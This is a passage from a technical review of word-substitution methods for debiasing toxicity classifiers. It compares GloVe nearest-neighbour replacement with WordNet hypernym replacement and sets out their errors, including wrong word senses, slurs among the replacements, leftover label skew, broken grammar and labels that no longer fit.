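| photoshop | adobe, illustrator, indesign | its maker and two sister products |
| period | periods, during, time | its plural, a preposition and a broader word |
| inner | outer, inside, innermost | its opposite and two related words |
| secretary | deputy, minister, treasurer | other offices |
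| charlotte | raleigh, nc, atlanta | places, although Charlotte is also a woman's name |

Only "vital" has a set of neighbours that could safely replace it. The other sets group words that appear in similar contexts. For example, "inner" and "outer" both come before "wall", "city" and "ear", so GloVe places them close together.

Identity words show the same pattern. GloVe's three nearest words to "filipino" are "pinoy" (an informal word for a Filipino), "filipinos" and "philippine", and one of the three nearest to "himself" is "herself". The name of a religion probably has the names of other religions among its neighbours, since people write about them in similar sentences. Drawing a replacement from those neighbours could then turn an attack on Muslims into an attack on Christians.

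Researchers check embeddings by comparing cosines with people's ratings of word pairs. Shao and colleagues report that GloVe's correlation with these ratings was only 0.37 on SimLex-999, where people rated pairs for likeness in meaning and gave low scores to words that are merely associated. On MTurk-771, which covers relatedness more generally, the correlation was 0.68. This suggests that GloVe is better at finding related words than words that mean the same. However, on WordSim-353, an older collection split into similar and related pairs, GloVe did slightly better on the similar ones (0.69 against 0.60).

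Replacing words with such neighbours can change a sentence's meaning, as Abdalla's altered notes show. The original note in his example describes a fifty-year-old man with alcoholic cirrhosis and hepatitis C. In the version with five neighbours, "male" became "female", "old" became "olf" and "alcoholic" became "abstainer". The abbreviation for hepatitis C became the one for hepatitis B in one version and the one for a different virus in another. Abdalla stresses that such terms aren't interchangeable, since they refer to different conditions.

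The misspellings came from the notes, because he trained his embedding on the same hurried writing he wanted to protect. GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia should include fewer misspellings, and those trained on Twitter more. A misspelled neighbour preserves the sentence's meaning, but if it is rare in the training data, it will take on nearly all of the original word's skew.

#### Several senses in one set

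GloVe doesn't separate a word's senses, so they all share one set of neighbours. If one sense is much more common in the source text, its neighbours can fill the whole set. This apparently happened to "charlotte", whose three neighbours all relate to the city. The same could happen to "straight" or "black". If the neighbours of "black" are mostly colours, the draw will produce sentences about "red people", and if they are mostly ethnic groups, it will produce "a new Hispanic desk". Using the centroid doesn't avoid the problem, since the average may lie between two senses.

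#### Slurs and stereotypes

A toxicity classifier's own embedding is an especially bad source of neighbours. Liu and Avci's ordinary classifier learned its word vectors from scratch while it learned to label Wikipedia comments. Nearly all of the ten words nearest to "gay" were swear words, insults or slurs. Training adjusted the vectors to separate toxic comments from harmless ones, so words that predicted toxicity ended up close together, whatever they meant. Replacing "gay" with these neighbours would turn harmless sentences into abuse.

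GloVe's training doesn't use toxicity labels, but the texts it learns from contain abuse. Elsafoury, in *Darkness can not drive out darkness*, measured how close identity words lie to swear words in five embeddings, including GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and on Twitter. She averaged the vectors of 427 swear words, took the cosine between that average and each identity word, and rescaled the results to between 0 and 1. Some embeddings linked identity words to swear words more strongly than other embeddings did. In those with stronger links, words for women, LGBTQ people and non-white ethnic groups were closer to the swear words than words for men, straight people and white groups were.

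Elsafoury also compared her scores with surveys of who experiences abuse online. The scores from the Twitter vectors matched one survey well and those from the Wikipedia vectors matched others, but each correlation rests on three groups, which is too few to show much. Because the scores are rescaled, they can rank words but don't show how near the swear words are. "Gay" could have the highest score in an embedding and still have no swear word among its five nearest neighbours, so a developer has to look at the neighbours themselves.

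Stereotypes can also affect the sets of neighbours. *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020) separates the neighbours of job titles into words that are close because of gender bias and words that are close for legitimate reasons. Job titles aren't identity words, but the same problem may affect proxy words, which NLPGuard's lists can include. If "headscarf" has neighbours that reflect prejudice about the women who wear it, replacing the word with those neighbours would add that prejudice to the training data.

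#### Different vectors, different neighbours

Two developers who start with the same word list can end up with different replacements, because a word's neighbours depend on the source text, as Elsafoury's comparison suggests, and on the training procedure. Liu and Avci also trained their classifier with a penalty for relying on identity words, using the same comments and network design. The neighbours of "gay" no longer included slurs, but they now included "tweaking", "heartening" and "desire", which are no better as replacements.

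Retraining GloVe with the same procedure can also change the neighbour sets, because training starts from random numbers. Small differences between runs matter most for a word whose fifth and sixth neighbours have nearly the same cosine similarity to it. Downloading published vectors avoids this if the developer records their version.

The draw is also random, so results vary between runs. Abdalla trained new embeddings on his altered notes and compared their cosines with expert ratings of medical terms. On a list of 34 pairs, one run with three neighbours per word did unexpectedly badly. He repeated the procedure five times and got an average correlation of 0.26, which was more than 0.10 higher than the bad run and close to the 0.28 he had measured before altering the notes. Anyone who alters a training set and retrains only once could easily mistake chance variation for an effect of the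 method.

### Why "synonym" is the wrong word

Greco and colleagues call the replacements "synonyms", but the published lists show that many of them aren't. The name makes the procedure sound safer than it is, because a reader would expect a synonym swap to preserve a sentence's meaning and keep its label correct. Neither is certain if "Muslim" can become "Christian" or "male" can become "female".

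True synonyms would cause a different problem, because they name the same protected group. "Homosexual", for example, is about as close to a synonym of "gay" as English has. A classifier trained on "homosexual" in place of "gay" would still be using sexual orientation, which NLPGuard aims to prevent. The swap also wouldn't bring in many neutral sentences, because "homosexual" is itself strongly skewed in Dixon and colleagues' Wikipedia data.

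Neighbour substitution therefore has two conflicting aims. Replacements that keep a sentence's meaning also keep the protected characteristic. Naming a different group can even out the skew between groups, but it changes who the sentence is about. An unrelated word would remove the characteristic but damage the sentence. Which neighbours count as faulty depends on the aim, and neither Badjatiya and colleagues nor Greco and colleagues separate these kinds of neighbour before drawing replacements.

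### Repairs

A common repair is to accept only neighbours with the same part of speech as the original word. Badjatiya and colleagues do this for the centroid but not for the random draw. The filter would remove "during" from the set for "period", which would prevent some ungrammatical sentences. It wouldn't remove "outer" from the set for "inner" or one religion from the set for another, because these share a part of speech. The filter also needs a part-of-speech tag for each neighbour. GloVe doesn't record how a word was used, so the program has to guess, for instance by taking each word's most common use.

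*A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (2021) collects results from experiments that used neighbour replacement to enlarge training data. With part-of-speech matching and GloVe vectors, the change in score ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 0.3. In one experiment on hate speech data, which used vectors trained on hate speech, the score fell by 22.7 points. The difference can't be attributed to part-of-speech matching alone, because the vectors also differed. The experiments measured classifier performance, not bias, so at most they suggest that carefully chosen neighbours do little harm to accuracy.

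Counter-fitting adjusts the vectors of a finished embedding, using lists of synonyms and opposites from a dictionary or similar source. It moves synonyms closer together and opposites further apart, while roughly preserving the other distances. The survey lists it among the methods researchers have combined with nearest-neighbour replacement. Counter-fitting should separate "inner" from "outer", but it may not separate "Muslim" from "Christian", since dictionaries don't usually list religions as opposites. If it makes synonyms the nearest neighbours, "gay" will more often become "homosexual", which improves the sentence but leaves the protected characteristic in place.

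Another fault is that gender bias can make words neighbours. *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* presents a version of GloVe that moves such neighbours far down the list and keeps legitimate ones close to where they were. This helps with gender stereotypes around job titles but was not designed for slurs, religions or misspellings. Not every debiasing method changes the neighbours much. In *Shielded Representations*, removing gender information changed only two of the 30 neighbours listed for ten randomly chosen words.

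Some researchers draw closer neighbours more often, in proportion to their cosines. This differs little from an even draw. If five neighbours have cosines of 0.80, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55, the nearest gets 24% of the draws and the furthest 17%, instead of 20% each. A minimum cosine would have more effect, because it would exclude distant words that get into the set only because K is fixed at five. A smaller K would also keep the replacements closer in meaning, but it would concentrate the skew on fewer words. In Abdalla's film review experiments, the classifiers lost more accuracy as the number of neighbours rose from three to nine.

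Abdalla also distinguishes between drawing a new replacement at every occurrence and drawing one for a whole note, for all of a patient's notes or for the entire dataset. For debiasing, one draw per comment seems a sensible compromise. A comment that mentions "gay" three times would get the same replacement each time and stay coherent, but different comments would still get different words. One draw for the entire dataset would transfer all the skew to a single neighbour.

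The most direct fix is to read each word's set of neighbours before using it. NLPGuard's list of 93 protected words gives 465 neighbours, which one person could check in an afternoon. NLPGuard's Identifier could first mark the neighbours that name a protected group, which would take about ten minutes. The developer could also remove slurs, misspellings and words that are rare in the training data.

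A strict check would leave some words with no replacement. For "Filipino", it would reject the neighbours "Pinoy", "filipinos" and "philippine" because they all refer to the same people or their country. A more general word such as "person" would be a better replacement, but cosine similarity measures only how alike two words' contexts are, not which word is more general.

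## Replacing a word with a more general one from WordNet

WordNet's hypernym links show which of two words is more general. Badjatiya and colleagues used these links because people write differently about similar groups. For example, hate speech mentions women more often than men, so a classifier learns to treat "women" and "men" differently. If both words are replaced with the same broader word, the classifier can't learn that difference. The team had also tried replacing names with labels such as PERSON and ORGANIZATION, but thought this removed too much of a sentence's content. They expected hypernyms to keep more of it.

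### The two procedures

Badjatiya and colleagues' program handles each bias-sensitive word like this:

1. Correct the spelling, because WordNet lacks many of the forms people use on Twitter.
2. Find the word's synset.
3. Move up a chosen number of hypernym links, called the starting level. At level 0 the search starts in the word's own synset, at level 1 in the synset of its immediate hypernym, and so on.
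4. Go through the words in the current synset, or in all of them if the chain has forked. Stop at the first word that already occurs in the training data.
5. If no word qualifies, move up one more link and repeat step 4.

The search is breadth-first, so it checks every synset one link away before any that is two links away. If several broader words qualify, the program picks one at random.

For "Muslim" at level 0, the search starts with the word's own synset, which contains "Muslim" and "Moslem". The next synset up in HyperDic is "religious person", a two-word phrase that won't match anything in a list of single words. Above that is "person", which is common in almost any text, so "Muslim" becomes "person".

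The search probably doesn't stop at "Muslim" itself because of capitalization. The procedure doesn't exclude the original word, and in the published results "homosexual" and "deaf" come back unchanged at level 0. But WordNet capitalizes "Muslim", "Sikh" and "Latino", so a program that compares them with lower-case training text won't find a match. If so, capitalization determines which words the program generalizes at level 0.

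Greco and colleagues use a simpler rule in NLPGuard. They replace each protected-attribute word with its first-level hypernym, the entry one link up, and don't describe checking the replacement against the training data. For example, "Muslim" becomes "religious person". This rule can't produce a synonym or a word as general as "entity", but the replacement may be rare in the training data or name another protected group.

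After retraining on the altered data, the classifier relied on 51 protected words. Of these, 32 were among the original 93, more than the 21 that remained after deletion. Some of the difference may come from words that have no hypernym in WordNet. Greco and colleagues don't explain what their program does with those words, but if it leaves them in place, the classifier can keep using them.

### The published replacements

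Badjatiya and colleagues list the replacements for eight words at six starting levels.

| Word | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| muslim | person | person | person | cause | entity | entity |
| sikh | disciple | disciple | follower | person | cause | entity |
| latino | inhabitant | inhabitant | inhabitant | person | cause | entity |
| homosexual | homosexual | person | cause | entity | entity | object |
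| gay | homosexual | person | cause | entity | entity | object |
| queer | (a slur for gay men) | homosexual | homosexual | person | cause | entity |
| straight | homosexual | person | cause | collection | entity | object |
| deaf | deaf | people | group | abstraction | entity | – |

At level 0, five of the eight words either stay the same or become another word for sexual orientation. The program is supposed to find hypernyms, but it starts in the word's own synset, so at this level it accepts synonyms. For example, "gay" becomes "homosexual" and "queer" becomes a slur. Requiring the replacement to occur in the training data doesn't filter out slurs, because a collection of abusive comments will contain most of the common ones.

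The change from "straight" to "homosexual" is harder to explain, and it reverses the meaning of the sentence. HyperDic's *straight* entry lists 21 senses, and the noun for a person has "heterosexual" as a synonym and "person" as its hypernym. Open English Wordnet arranges these words in the same way. "Homosexual" appears in the HyperDic entry only in the definition of an adjective, "not homosexual". The program may have matched a word in that definition, or someone may have made a mistake when preparing the table.

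"Collection", the level 3 replacement for "straight", almost certainly comes from the wrong sense of the word. A straight is also a poker hand, which is a collection of cards. The replacements at levels 1 and 2, "person" and "cause", fit the sense that refers to people, so the program seems to have followed several senses at once.

The program used the noun sense of "deaf", as in "the deaf", which refers to a whole group. Its chain of hypernyms therefore includes "people" and "group" but not "person". In ordinary comments, "deaf" is often an adjective, so the replacement would turn "a deaf student" into "a people student".

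The higher levels give categories too broad to mean anything. "Cause" is among them because of how WordNet classifies people. Linked Data Fragments' *Matches in WordNet 3.1*, an online copy of the database, records two hypernyms for "person", "organism" and "causal agent", and the second has "cause" as a synonym. Open English Wordnet still lists that synonym and defines the category as anything that produces an effect or is responsible for events. In ordinary writing, though, "cause" refers to the cause of an accident or a charitable cause, so the program would mix sentences about Muslims with sentences about accidents.

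The fork above "person" is also why "gay" becomes "entity" at levels 3 and 4 but "object" at level 5, even though "object" is the narrower term. The shorter route, through "causal agent", reaches the top of the hierarchy by level 4, while the longer route, through "organism", reaches only "object" by level 5. The starting level counts links, so a larger number doesn't always mean a more general word.

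No single level works for the whole list. "Person" would be a reasonable replacement for any of these words, but only four of them become "person" at level 1. At level 3, "sikh", "latino" and "queer" become "person", but by then "muslim" has become "cause" and "gay" has become "entity".

### Why "Hindu" needs three levels and "Muslim" two

Badjatiya and colleagues note that "Hindu" requires three levels of generalization and "Muslim" only two, and they suggest adjusting the number of levels for each word.

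For this pair, the problem is the choice of sense. HyperDic gives two noun senses for "Hindu". The first is a native or inhabitant of India, and its hypernym is "Asian". HyperDic's *asian* entry lists "inhabitant" and "person of color" as the hypernyms of "Asian", followed by "person". The second sense is a person who adheres to Hinduism, and its hypernym is "religious person", the same as for "Muslim".

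| Word and sense | One link up | Two links up | Three links up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | religious person | person | organism, causal agent |
| Hindu (religion) | religious person | person | organism, causal agent |
| Hindu (native of India) | Asian | inhabitant, person of color | person |

Both words reach "person" within two links if the program uses the religious sense of "Hindu". Adjusting the number of levels would also bring both words to "person", but the program would still be using the wrong sense. Under NLPGuard's rule, that mistake would replace "Hindu" with "Asian", a word for race instead of religion. Open English Wordnet, the newer database, has the same problem because it also lists the geographic sense first.

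Comparable identity words can be different numbers of links below "person". HyperDic puts "African" directly under "person", while "Asian" is two links away. A rule that moves up one link therefore replaces "African" with "person" but "Asian" with "inhabitant" or "person of color". The altered data still distinguish between the two groups, and "person of color" still refers to race. "Sikh" is three links from "person", through "disciple" and "follower", although it names a religious group just as "Muslim" does.

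### What pooling does to label skew

The table below shows how the counts change when "person" replaces "gay" and "Muslim", and "disciple" replaces "Sikh". The counts for "gay" and "Muslim" are the earlier Wikipedia estimates, and the others are invented. The table assumes that no comment contains more than one of the words. The overall toxic share is 9.6%.

| Word | Comments | Toxic | Share toxic | Label skew |
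|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay, before replacement | 639 | 368 | 58% | +48 points |
| Muslim, before replacement | 128 | 25 | 19% | +10 points |
| person, before replacement | 3,000 | 240 | 8% | −2 points |
| person, with "gay" and "Muslim" added | 3,767 | 633 | 17% | +7 points |
| Sikh, before replacement | 50 | 30 | 60% | +50 points |
| disciple, before replacement | 2 | 0 | 0% | −10 points |
| disciple, with "Sikh" added | 52 | 30 | 58% | +48 points |

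The 48-point skew for "gay" shrinks to seven points for "person", mostly because 3,000 comments already contained "person" and 8% of those were toxic. Pooling the two groups under a word that occurs nowhere else would give 393 toxic comments out of 767, or 51%. If "person" had occurred in only 300 comments, with 8% of them toxic, the pooled share would be 39%.

Even with 3,000 comments, the method has made "person" a mild sign of toxicity. To bring the toxic share of comments containing "person" down to 9.6%, the word would have to occur in about 20,000 other comments, roughly one in six of the dataset. So a hypernym dilutes the skew better than five embedding neighbours if it is much more common than they are, but it doesn't remove the toxic comments.

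"Disciple" has almost the same skew as "Sikh" had, because nearly all the sentences that now contain it were about Sikhs before the replacement. Badjatiya and colleagues' program would accept this replacement because it only checks that the word occurs in the training data, and two comments are enough. Requiring a minimum frequency would be better. With a threshold of 1,000 comments, for example, the search would pass over "disciple" and probably "follower", then stop at "person".

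### Words that WordNet lacks

Badjatiya and colleagues attribute some of WordNet's weak results on Twitter to missing slang, because a program can't generalize a word that it can't look up. They also point to the small vocabulary of their Twitter dataset, which leaves fewer acceptable replacements.

Domingo, Gonzalez-Ferrero and Gonzalez-Dios (2021), in *What is on Social Media that is not in WordNet?*, measured how many words in tweets are missing from WordNet. The tweets were grouped by the ethnic group most strongly associated with them, based on census data for the places where people posted, so the grouping doesn't reliably identify an individual author's ethnicity. In English tweets associated with Black Americans, 16.4% of the words were missing, compared with 15.0% for Hispanic and 13.3% for white Americans. The Black sample also contained more distinct missing words than the white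 one (5,215 against 3,221), even though it was smaller.

These percentages overstate how much slang WordNet lacks, because WordNet leaves out pronouns, prepositions and other function words by design. But many of the missing words were informal spellings such as "bruh", "thang" and "prolly". If such a word is on the replacement list, it stays in the data and its skew is unchanged. This will probably happen most often in tweets by Black Americans.

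WordNet is poorly suited to the words that Badjatiya and colleagues' methods found on Twitter. "My" is a function word, which WordNet does not cover, and Domingo and colleagues list "goodnight", written as one word, among the missing terms. Spelling correction can turn "tryin" into "trying", but it can also replace an unfamiliar word with a familiar one that has a different meaning. If the unfamiliar word is a new term for an identity, that could be worse than finding no entry.

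WordNet's coverage of gender identity is also patchy. In *An Analysis of WordNet's Coverage of Gender Identity*, Hicks, Rutherford and colleagues (2016) collected terms from Twitter and a large American survey of transgender people and grouped spelling variants together. WordNet 3.0 had a relevant entry for 39% of the groups. Another 28% were compounds that it covered only in part, and it had nothing for the remaining 33%. The missing words included "cisgender" (not transgender) and "agender".

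Even the 39% figure may overstate how useful WordNet is for replacing identity words. Hicks and colleagues checked whether a relevant entry existed but not whether its definition was accurate, and replacement also requires a sensible hypernym. They found that WordNet's entries for "gender" cover biology and reproductive roles, but not gender as a social role. Anyone adding "agender" would therefore have to decide where it belongs in the hierarchy.

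They suggest that survey answers could help with such decisions. If most people who strongly identify as transgender also strongly identify as genderqueer, but not the other way round, "genderqueer" might be the broader term. However, overlap between groups of people isn't quite the same as a relation between word meanings. Most professional basketball players are tall, for example, but being tall is not part of what "basketball player" means.

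Specialist vocabularies could fill some of WordNet's gaps. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, drew 414 terms from GSSO, a hand-curated vocabulary of gender and sexuality, 215 from its successor, lgbtDB, and 251 from Wiktionary, a user-written dictionary. Such lists would help a developer recognize words that WordNet lacks, but someone would still have to choose a broader word for each.

### Offensive entries

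The slur that replaced "queer" is one of many problem entries in WordNet. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) examined ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures whose categories come from WordNet. Twelve graduate students reviewed its 2,832 categories of people and flagged 1,593 (56%) as unsafe.

The 56% that reviewers flagged includes "sensitive" categories as well as slurs. Sensitive categories, such as those for religion or sexual orientation, are not offensive in themselves but may offend when someone applies them wrongly. Keeping a computer from labelling strangers' photographs with them is reasonable, but a text replacement program has to handle these words. A developer who used the flagged categories as a blocklist would exclude most slurs but probably also some harmless replacements.

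Filtering by definition is not reliable either. When building ImageNet in 2009, its creators removed synsets whose definitions contained "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or "slur", but Yang and colleagues still found offensive ones. *How Contentious Terms About People and Cultures are Used* (2023) helps explain why, reporting that only 11 of the 117 WordNet entries it found with contentious terms carried any warning. One synset describes an old word for Black people as archaic and pejorative, while another lists the same word as an ordinary synonym of "colored". A level 0 search could return the word from the second synset, which has no warning.

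Open English Wordnet has removed some of these entries. *Mapping Wordnets on the Fly with Permanent Sense Keys* (2023) compared the 2021 edition with WordNet 3.0 and found 205 synsets that its automatic method couldn't match. Several racially offensive synsets had really disappeared, including one that WordNet 3.0 had defined as an ethnic slur for Black people. But 62 of the 205 were adjectives that the editors had only reclassified, so the total is a poor measure of how many slurs were removed.

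Developers get these revisions only if they choose the newer database. Domingo and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that NLTK, which Greco and colleagues used to get their hypernyms, still relied on the original Princeton WordNet.

Wiktionary's categories of derogatory, vulgar and offensive terms could provide a further check. *Explain the Flag* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, gathered 11,310 English candidates from these categories. That was too many to review by hand, so the team filtered them with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a language model made by Anthropic. Debiasing needs much less work, because a program can compare its proposed replacements with the list and a person can read the matches. Even NLPGuard's 93 protected words produce at most 93 first-level hypernyms if the program picks one for each.

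### Choosing the right sense

Always taking the first sense is a poor rule for identity words. It would choose the geographic sense of "Hindu" and miss the sense of "black" that refers to people, which is the fifth noun sense in the original WordNet. A word sense disambiguation program, which estimates which sense a word has in a sentence, could select the synset before the search for a hypernym.

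Omarov and Kondrak (2023), in *Grounding the Lexical Substitution Task in Entailment*, show how to use these estimates without committing to a single sense. For a replacement w in a sentence C, they add up the probabilities over every sense s of the original word:

P(w | C) = Σ P(w | C, s) × P(s | C)

P(s | C) is the probability that the sentence uses sense s. P(w | C, s) is the probability that w is the right replacement given that sense. For example, "Hindu" might have a 70% chance of meaning the religion in a sentence and a 30% chance of meaning a native of India. For the religious sense, a program gives "religious person" and "person" 50% each. For the geographic sense, it gives "Asian" 60% and "person" 40%. The totals are then as follows.

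| Replacement | Religious sense | Geographic sense | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| person | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.47 |
| religious person | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Asian | 0 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.18 |

"Person" is the preferred replacement because it is acceptable in both senses, so mistaking the sense would do less damage. Adding sense information in this way raised scores on standard word-substitution tests by up to 4.9 points.

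But those tests reward a different kind of replacement from the one debiasing needs. Omarov and Kondrak consider a substitute good if the original and altered sentences imply each other. "I own a car" implies "I own a vehicle", but the reverse isn't true, so "vehicle" qualifies only if the rest of the text makes clear that the vehicle is a car. Debiasing needs the implication to run in only one direction. "Ahmed is a Muslim" should imply "Ahmed is a person", but if the altered sentence also implied that Ahmed was a Muslim, the classifier could still use his religion. The formula is useful for debiasing, but a program trained to find good substitutes in Omarov and Kondrak's sense would tend to preserve the identity.

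### Choosing the right level

A program can look for the lowest category that all the groups share instead of counting links. For "Muslim" and the religious sense of "Hindu", that category is "religious person". Replacing both words with "religious person" hides which religion a comment mentions, but still shows that it mentions one. This would suit Dixon and colleagues' goal of equal performance across groups better than NLPGuard's goal of ignoring religion altogether.

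A single word can make the shared category much more general. Adding "Sikh" raises it to "person", because the chain for "Sikh" doesn't pass through "religious person". Adding "deaf" in its WordNet sense as a noun for a group raises it to "entity", where the chains for "people" and "person" meet. Restricting the search to senses that refer to an individual would avoid the jump to "entity". The developer could also find a separate category for each characteristic, so that an odd entry for disability wouldn't affect the words for religion.

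*Generation of Replacement Options in Text Sanitization* (Olstad, Papadopoulou and Lison, 2023) describes an earlier privacy method called t-plausibility, which generalizes identifying words until at least t different documents could have produced the same altered text. A debiasing method could use a similar rule and require each replacement to stand for at least five of the groups on the list, which would rule out "disciple" if it stood only for Sikhs.

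Information content offers a measure of generality that doesn't depend on the number of links:

IC(c) = −log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability that a noun picked at random from a large body of text refers to category c or to anything below it. "Entity" covers every noun, so its probability is 1 and its information content is 0. Narrower categories have higher information content. The figures below are invented examples for a text with a million nouns.

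| Category | Nouns in or below it | Information content |
|---|---|---|
| entity | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| person | 100,000 | 3.3 |
| follower | 2,000 | 9.0 |
| religious person | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| disciple | 50 | 14.3 |

Suppose the program moves up until the information content is no higher than 5. From "Muslim", it passes "religious person" and stops at "person". From "Sikh", it passes "disciple" and "follower" and also stops at "person", one link further up. It doesn't go on to "cause" in either case. NLTK already includes code for reading information content values, so this wouldn't be hard to try.

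The measure still depends on correct senses. "Straight" can mean a heterosexual person or a poker hand, and a count that ignores senses will mix some of the people with the hands. The measure also describes how broad a category is, not how often people use the word for it. "Causal agent" is a broader category than "person" because it includes every person, but hardly anyone writes "causal agent". A program would therefore also need the minimum frequency, to ensure that the replacement already appears in enough sentences to dilute the skew.

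People don't agree on the right level either. Olstad and colleagues used Wikidata, a database connected to Wikipedia, to build chains of increasingly broad terms, such as "drummer", "percussionist", "musician", "artist" and "person". Nine annotators then chose replacements in 553 short biographies, trying to hide who each person was while keeping the text informative. For demographic details such as job, education and ethnicity, they chose the term one level up 26% of the time, two levels up 20%, a higher one 24%, and a row of asterisks 31%.

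The annotators' agreement, averaged over pairs and corrected for chance, was 0.61, and individual pairs ranged from 0.46 to 0.85. They were protecting privacy and might have chosen differently if the aim had been to reduce bias. Still, the spread suggests that a single fixed level of generality is a bad idea, even for human editors with a good set of options.

A newer database won't necessarily be more reliable than WordNet. *OpenGloss* (2025), a machine-generated dictionary and network of word meanings, covers encyclopedic material that WordNet omits, but its own quality check found problems with the hypernyms in 30% of the entries examined. For a list of about 90 words, writing the replacements by hand is probably quicker than fixing the hypernym search. Most of the replacements will be "person", which makes the method very similar to using a single placeholder for all groups, except that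 "person" already appears in harmless sentences.

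## Checking the altered sentences for grammar, meaning and correct labels

A replacement that looks sensible in a word list can still make a sentence ungrammatical or change its meaning, and both substitution methods keep the original label even if it no longer fits. Badjatiya et al. and Greco et al. evaluated their altered datasets by testing classifiers trained on them. Reading a sample of the sentences before training would catch faults that can't be diagnosed from a classifier's score.

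The table shows replacements for "Muslim" in the sentence "No Muslim should live in this town", which a labeller has marked as hateful. The embedding neighbours are invented but plausible, and the hypernyms come from WordNet.

| Altered sentence | Source of the replacement | Grammar | Meaning | Is "hateful" still right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Christian should live in this town. | neighbour | correct | attacks another religion | yes |
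| No Islamic should live in this town. | neighbour | broken | still clear | yes |
| No religious person should live in this town. | hypernym, one link up | correct | attacks all believers | yes |
| No person should live in this town. | hypernym, two links up | correct | attacks nobody | no |

The ungrammatical sentence has the right label, but the last one is mislabelled. Because the last sentence reads well, perhaps as a comment about a town with poisoned water, someone who checked only whether the sentences looked natural would approve it.

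### Are the replacements synonyms?

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, measured how often automatic synonym replacements are really synonyms. They used news stories in which other researchers' programs had swapped words for supposed synonyms to test whether a classifier would change its answer. For each swapped word, Chiang and Lee had a program estimate its sense in the sentence and then look up the replacement in WordNet. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" is a synonym of "recommend" in the right sense, while "urge" is a synonym in a different sense.

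| Source of replacements | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Another form of the same word | Antonym or none of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet synonyms | 20% | 75% | 4% | under 1% |
| GloVe neighbours (counter-fitted) | 0.7% | 3% | 5% | 91% |
| BERT, with the word hidden | 0.3% | 1% | 2% | 97% |
| BERT, with the word visible | 0.5% | 2% | 4% | 94% |

The WordNet row covers 26,600 swaps a program actually made. The other rows cover the 30 candidates each method produced per word. In a story about a private team of rocket builders, the GloVe candidates for "private" included "confidentiality", "deprived" and "soldier".

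I wouldn't expect these exact percentages in debiasing.

 

The program kept swaps that pushed the classifier towards a wrong answer, which probably favoured bad swaps. NLPGuard also uses five neighbours instead of 30, and the nearest five should be better. But the 30 candidates contained only 0.22 right-sense synonyms on average, so these would make up only about 4% of the nearest five even if they were always among them. The test also used WordNet as the standard instead of human raters, so replacing "Muslim" with "person" would fall in the last column, although a developer may want exactly that.

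People still need to read the altered sentences because automatic filters miss many errors. Chiang and Lee found that requiring a minimum cosine similarity between word vectors could screen out antonyms and random words but barely separated right-sense synonyms from wrong-sense ones. It scored 0.63 at separating the two kinds of synonym, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Comparing vectors for whole sentences did no better, because antonyms lowered the similarity about as little as synonyms did. When Chiang and Lee deliberately introduced errors into an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence, the grammar checker LanguageTool reported only 0.97 errors per sentence.

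### Grammatical damage

WordNet lists words in their dictionary forms, which often don't fit the sentence. Xiang, Wang and Cortés Lemos (2026), in *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin*, used WordNet synonyms to create extra training examples, and "traumatised refugees" became "shock refugees". The sense is probably right, since "shock" can mean "traumatise", but the sentence needed "shocked". Similarly, a script that replaces "Muslims" with "person" puts a singular noun where the sentence needs a plural.

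The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.528 without extra examples and 0.417 with the synonym versions added. Adding examples made by deleting a random word also lowered the score, to 0.433, so the bad synonyms probably don't explain the whole drop.

Hand-made lists of word pairs also introduce errors. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, describe a widely used program that swaps male and female words. It turned "her Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" into "his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". In another biography, it changed "Laura" to "Anthony" but left "herself" unchanged because the list lacked that word.

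Tokpo and Calders measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a language model can predict a text more easily. The biographies' perplexity rose only slightly, from 56.6 before the swaps to 59.8 afterwards, even though the swaps produced errors such as a degree in "Spinster". A set of unaltered internet comments scored 100.8, perhaps because of their typing and grammar mistakes. A fixed perplexity limit would probably reject many genuine comments and let many broken sentences through.

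The problem is worse in languages where other words have to agree with the noun. In Spanish, "un musulmán honrado" means "an honest Muslim". "Persona" ("person") is grammatically feminine, so the article and adjective also have to change, giving "una persona honrada". A script that replaces only the noun produces the ungrammatical "un persona honrado".

Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, found similar errors when they swapped group terms in Dutch. Some sentences had "jong" ("young") where a plural noun required "jonge", and others had an adjective where a noun belonged. Sorting the terms by part of speech helped, but some Dutch words, such as "Chinese", can be either adjectives or nouns. Tokpo and Calders mention a 2019 method by Zmigrod and colleagues that uses grammatical analysis to swap gender in languages with many word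 endings.

It isn't clear how much bad grammar harms a classifier. The accuracy of Bauer and colleagues' classifiers rose from 75% to 79% after training on these faulty swaps, but they also had many more training examples. A recurring fault is more worrying. If 58% of the comments containing "gay" are toxic, and the replacement leaves the same odd construction in all of them, that construction becomes a sign of toxicity.

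### When the original label becomes wrong

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a set of test sentences for hate speech classifiers, defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. By this definition, "Death to all capitalists" is abusive but not hateful. Replacing "Muslim" with "person" can therefore remove the reason for a "hateful" label. If the label stays, the classifier learns that hostility towards people in general is hate speech.

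How much harm it does to generalise a comment's target depends on what the labels mean. The Wikipedia data labels a comment toxic if it is so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it might make someone leave a discussion. A comment can be toxic in this sense whoever it attacks, so generalising the target does less harm. The same is true of Badjatiya and colleagues' Twitter data, where the "hateful" class includes tweets that are merely offensive.

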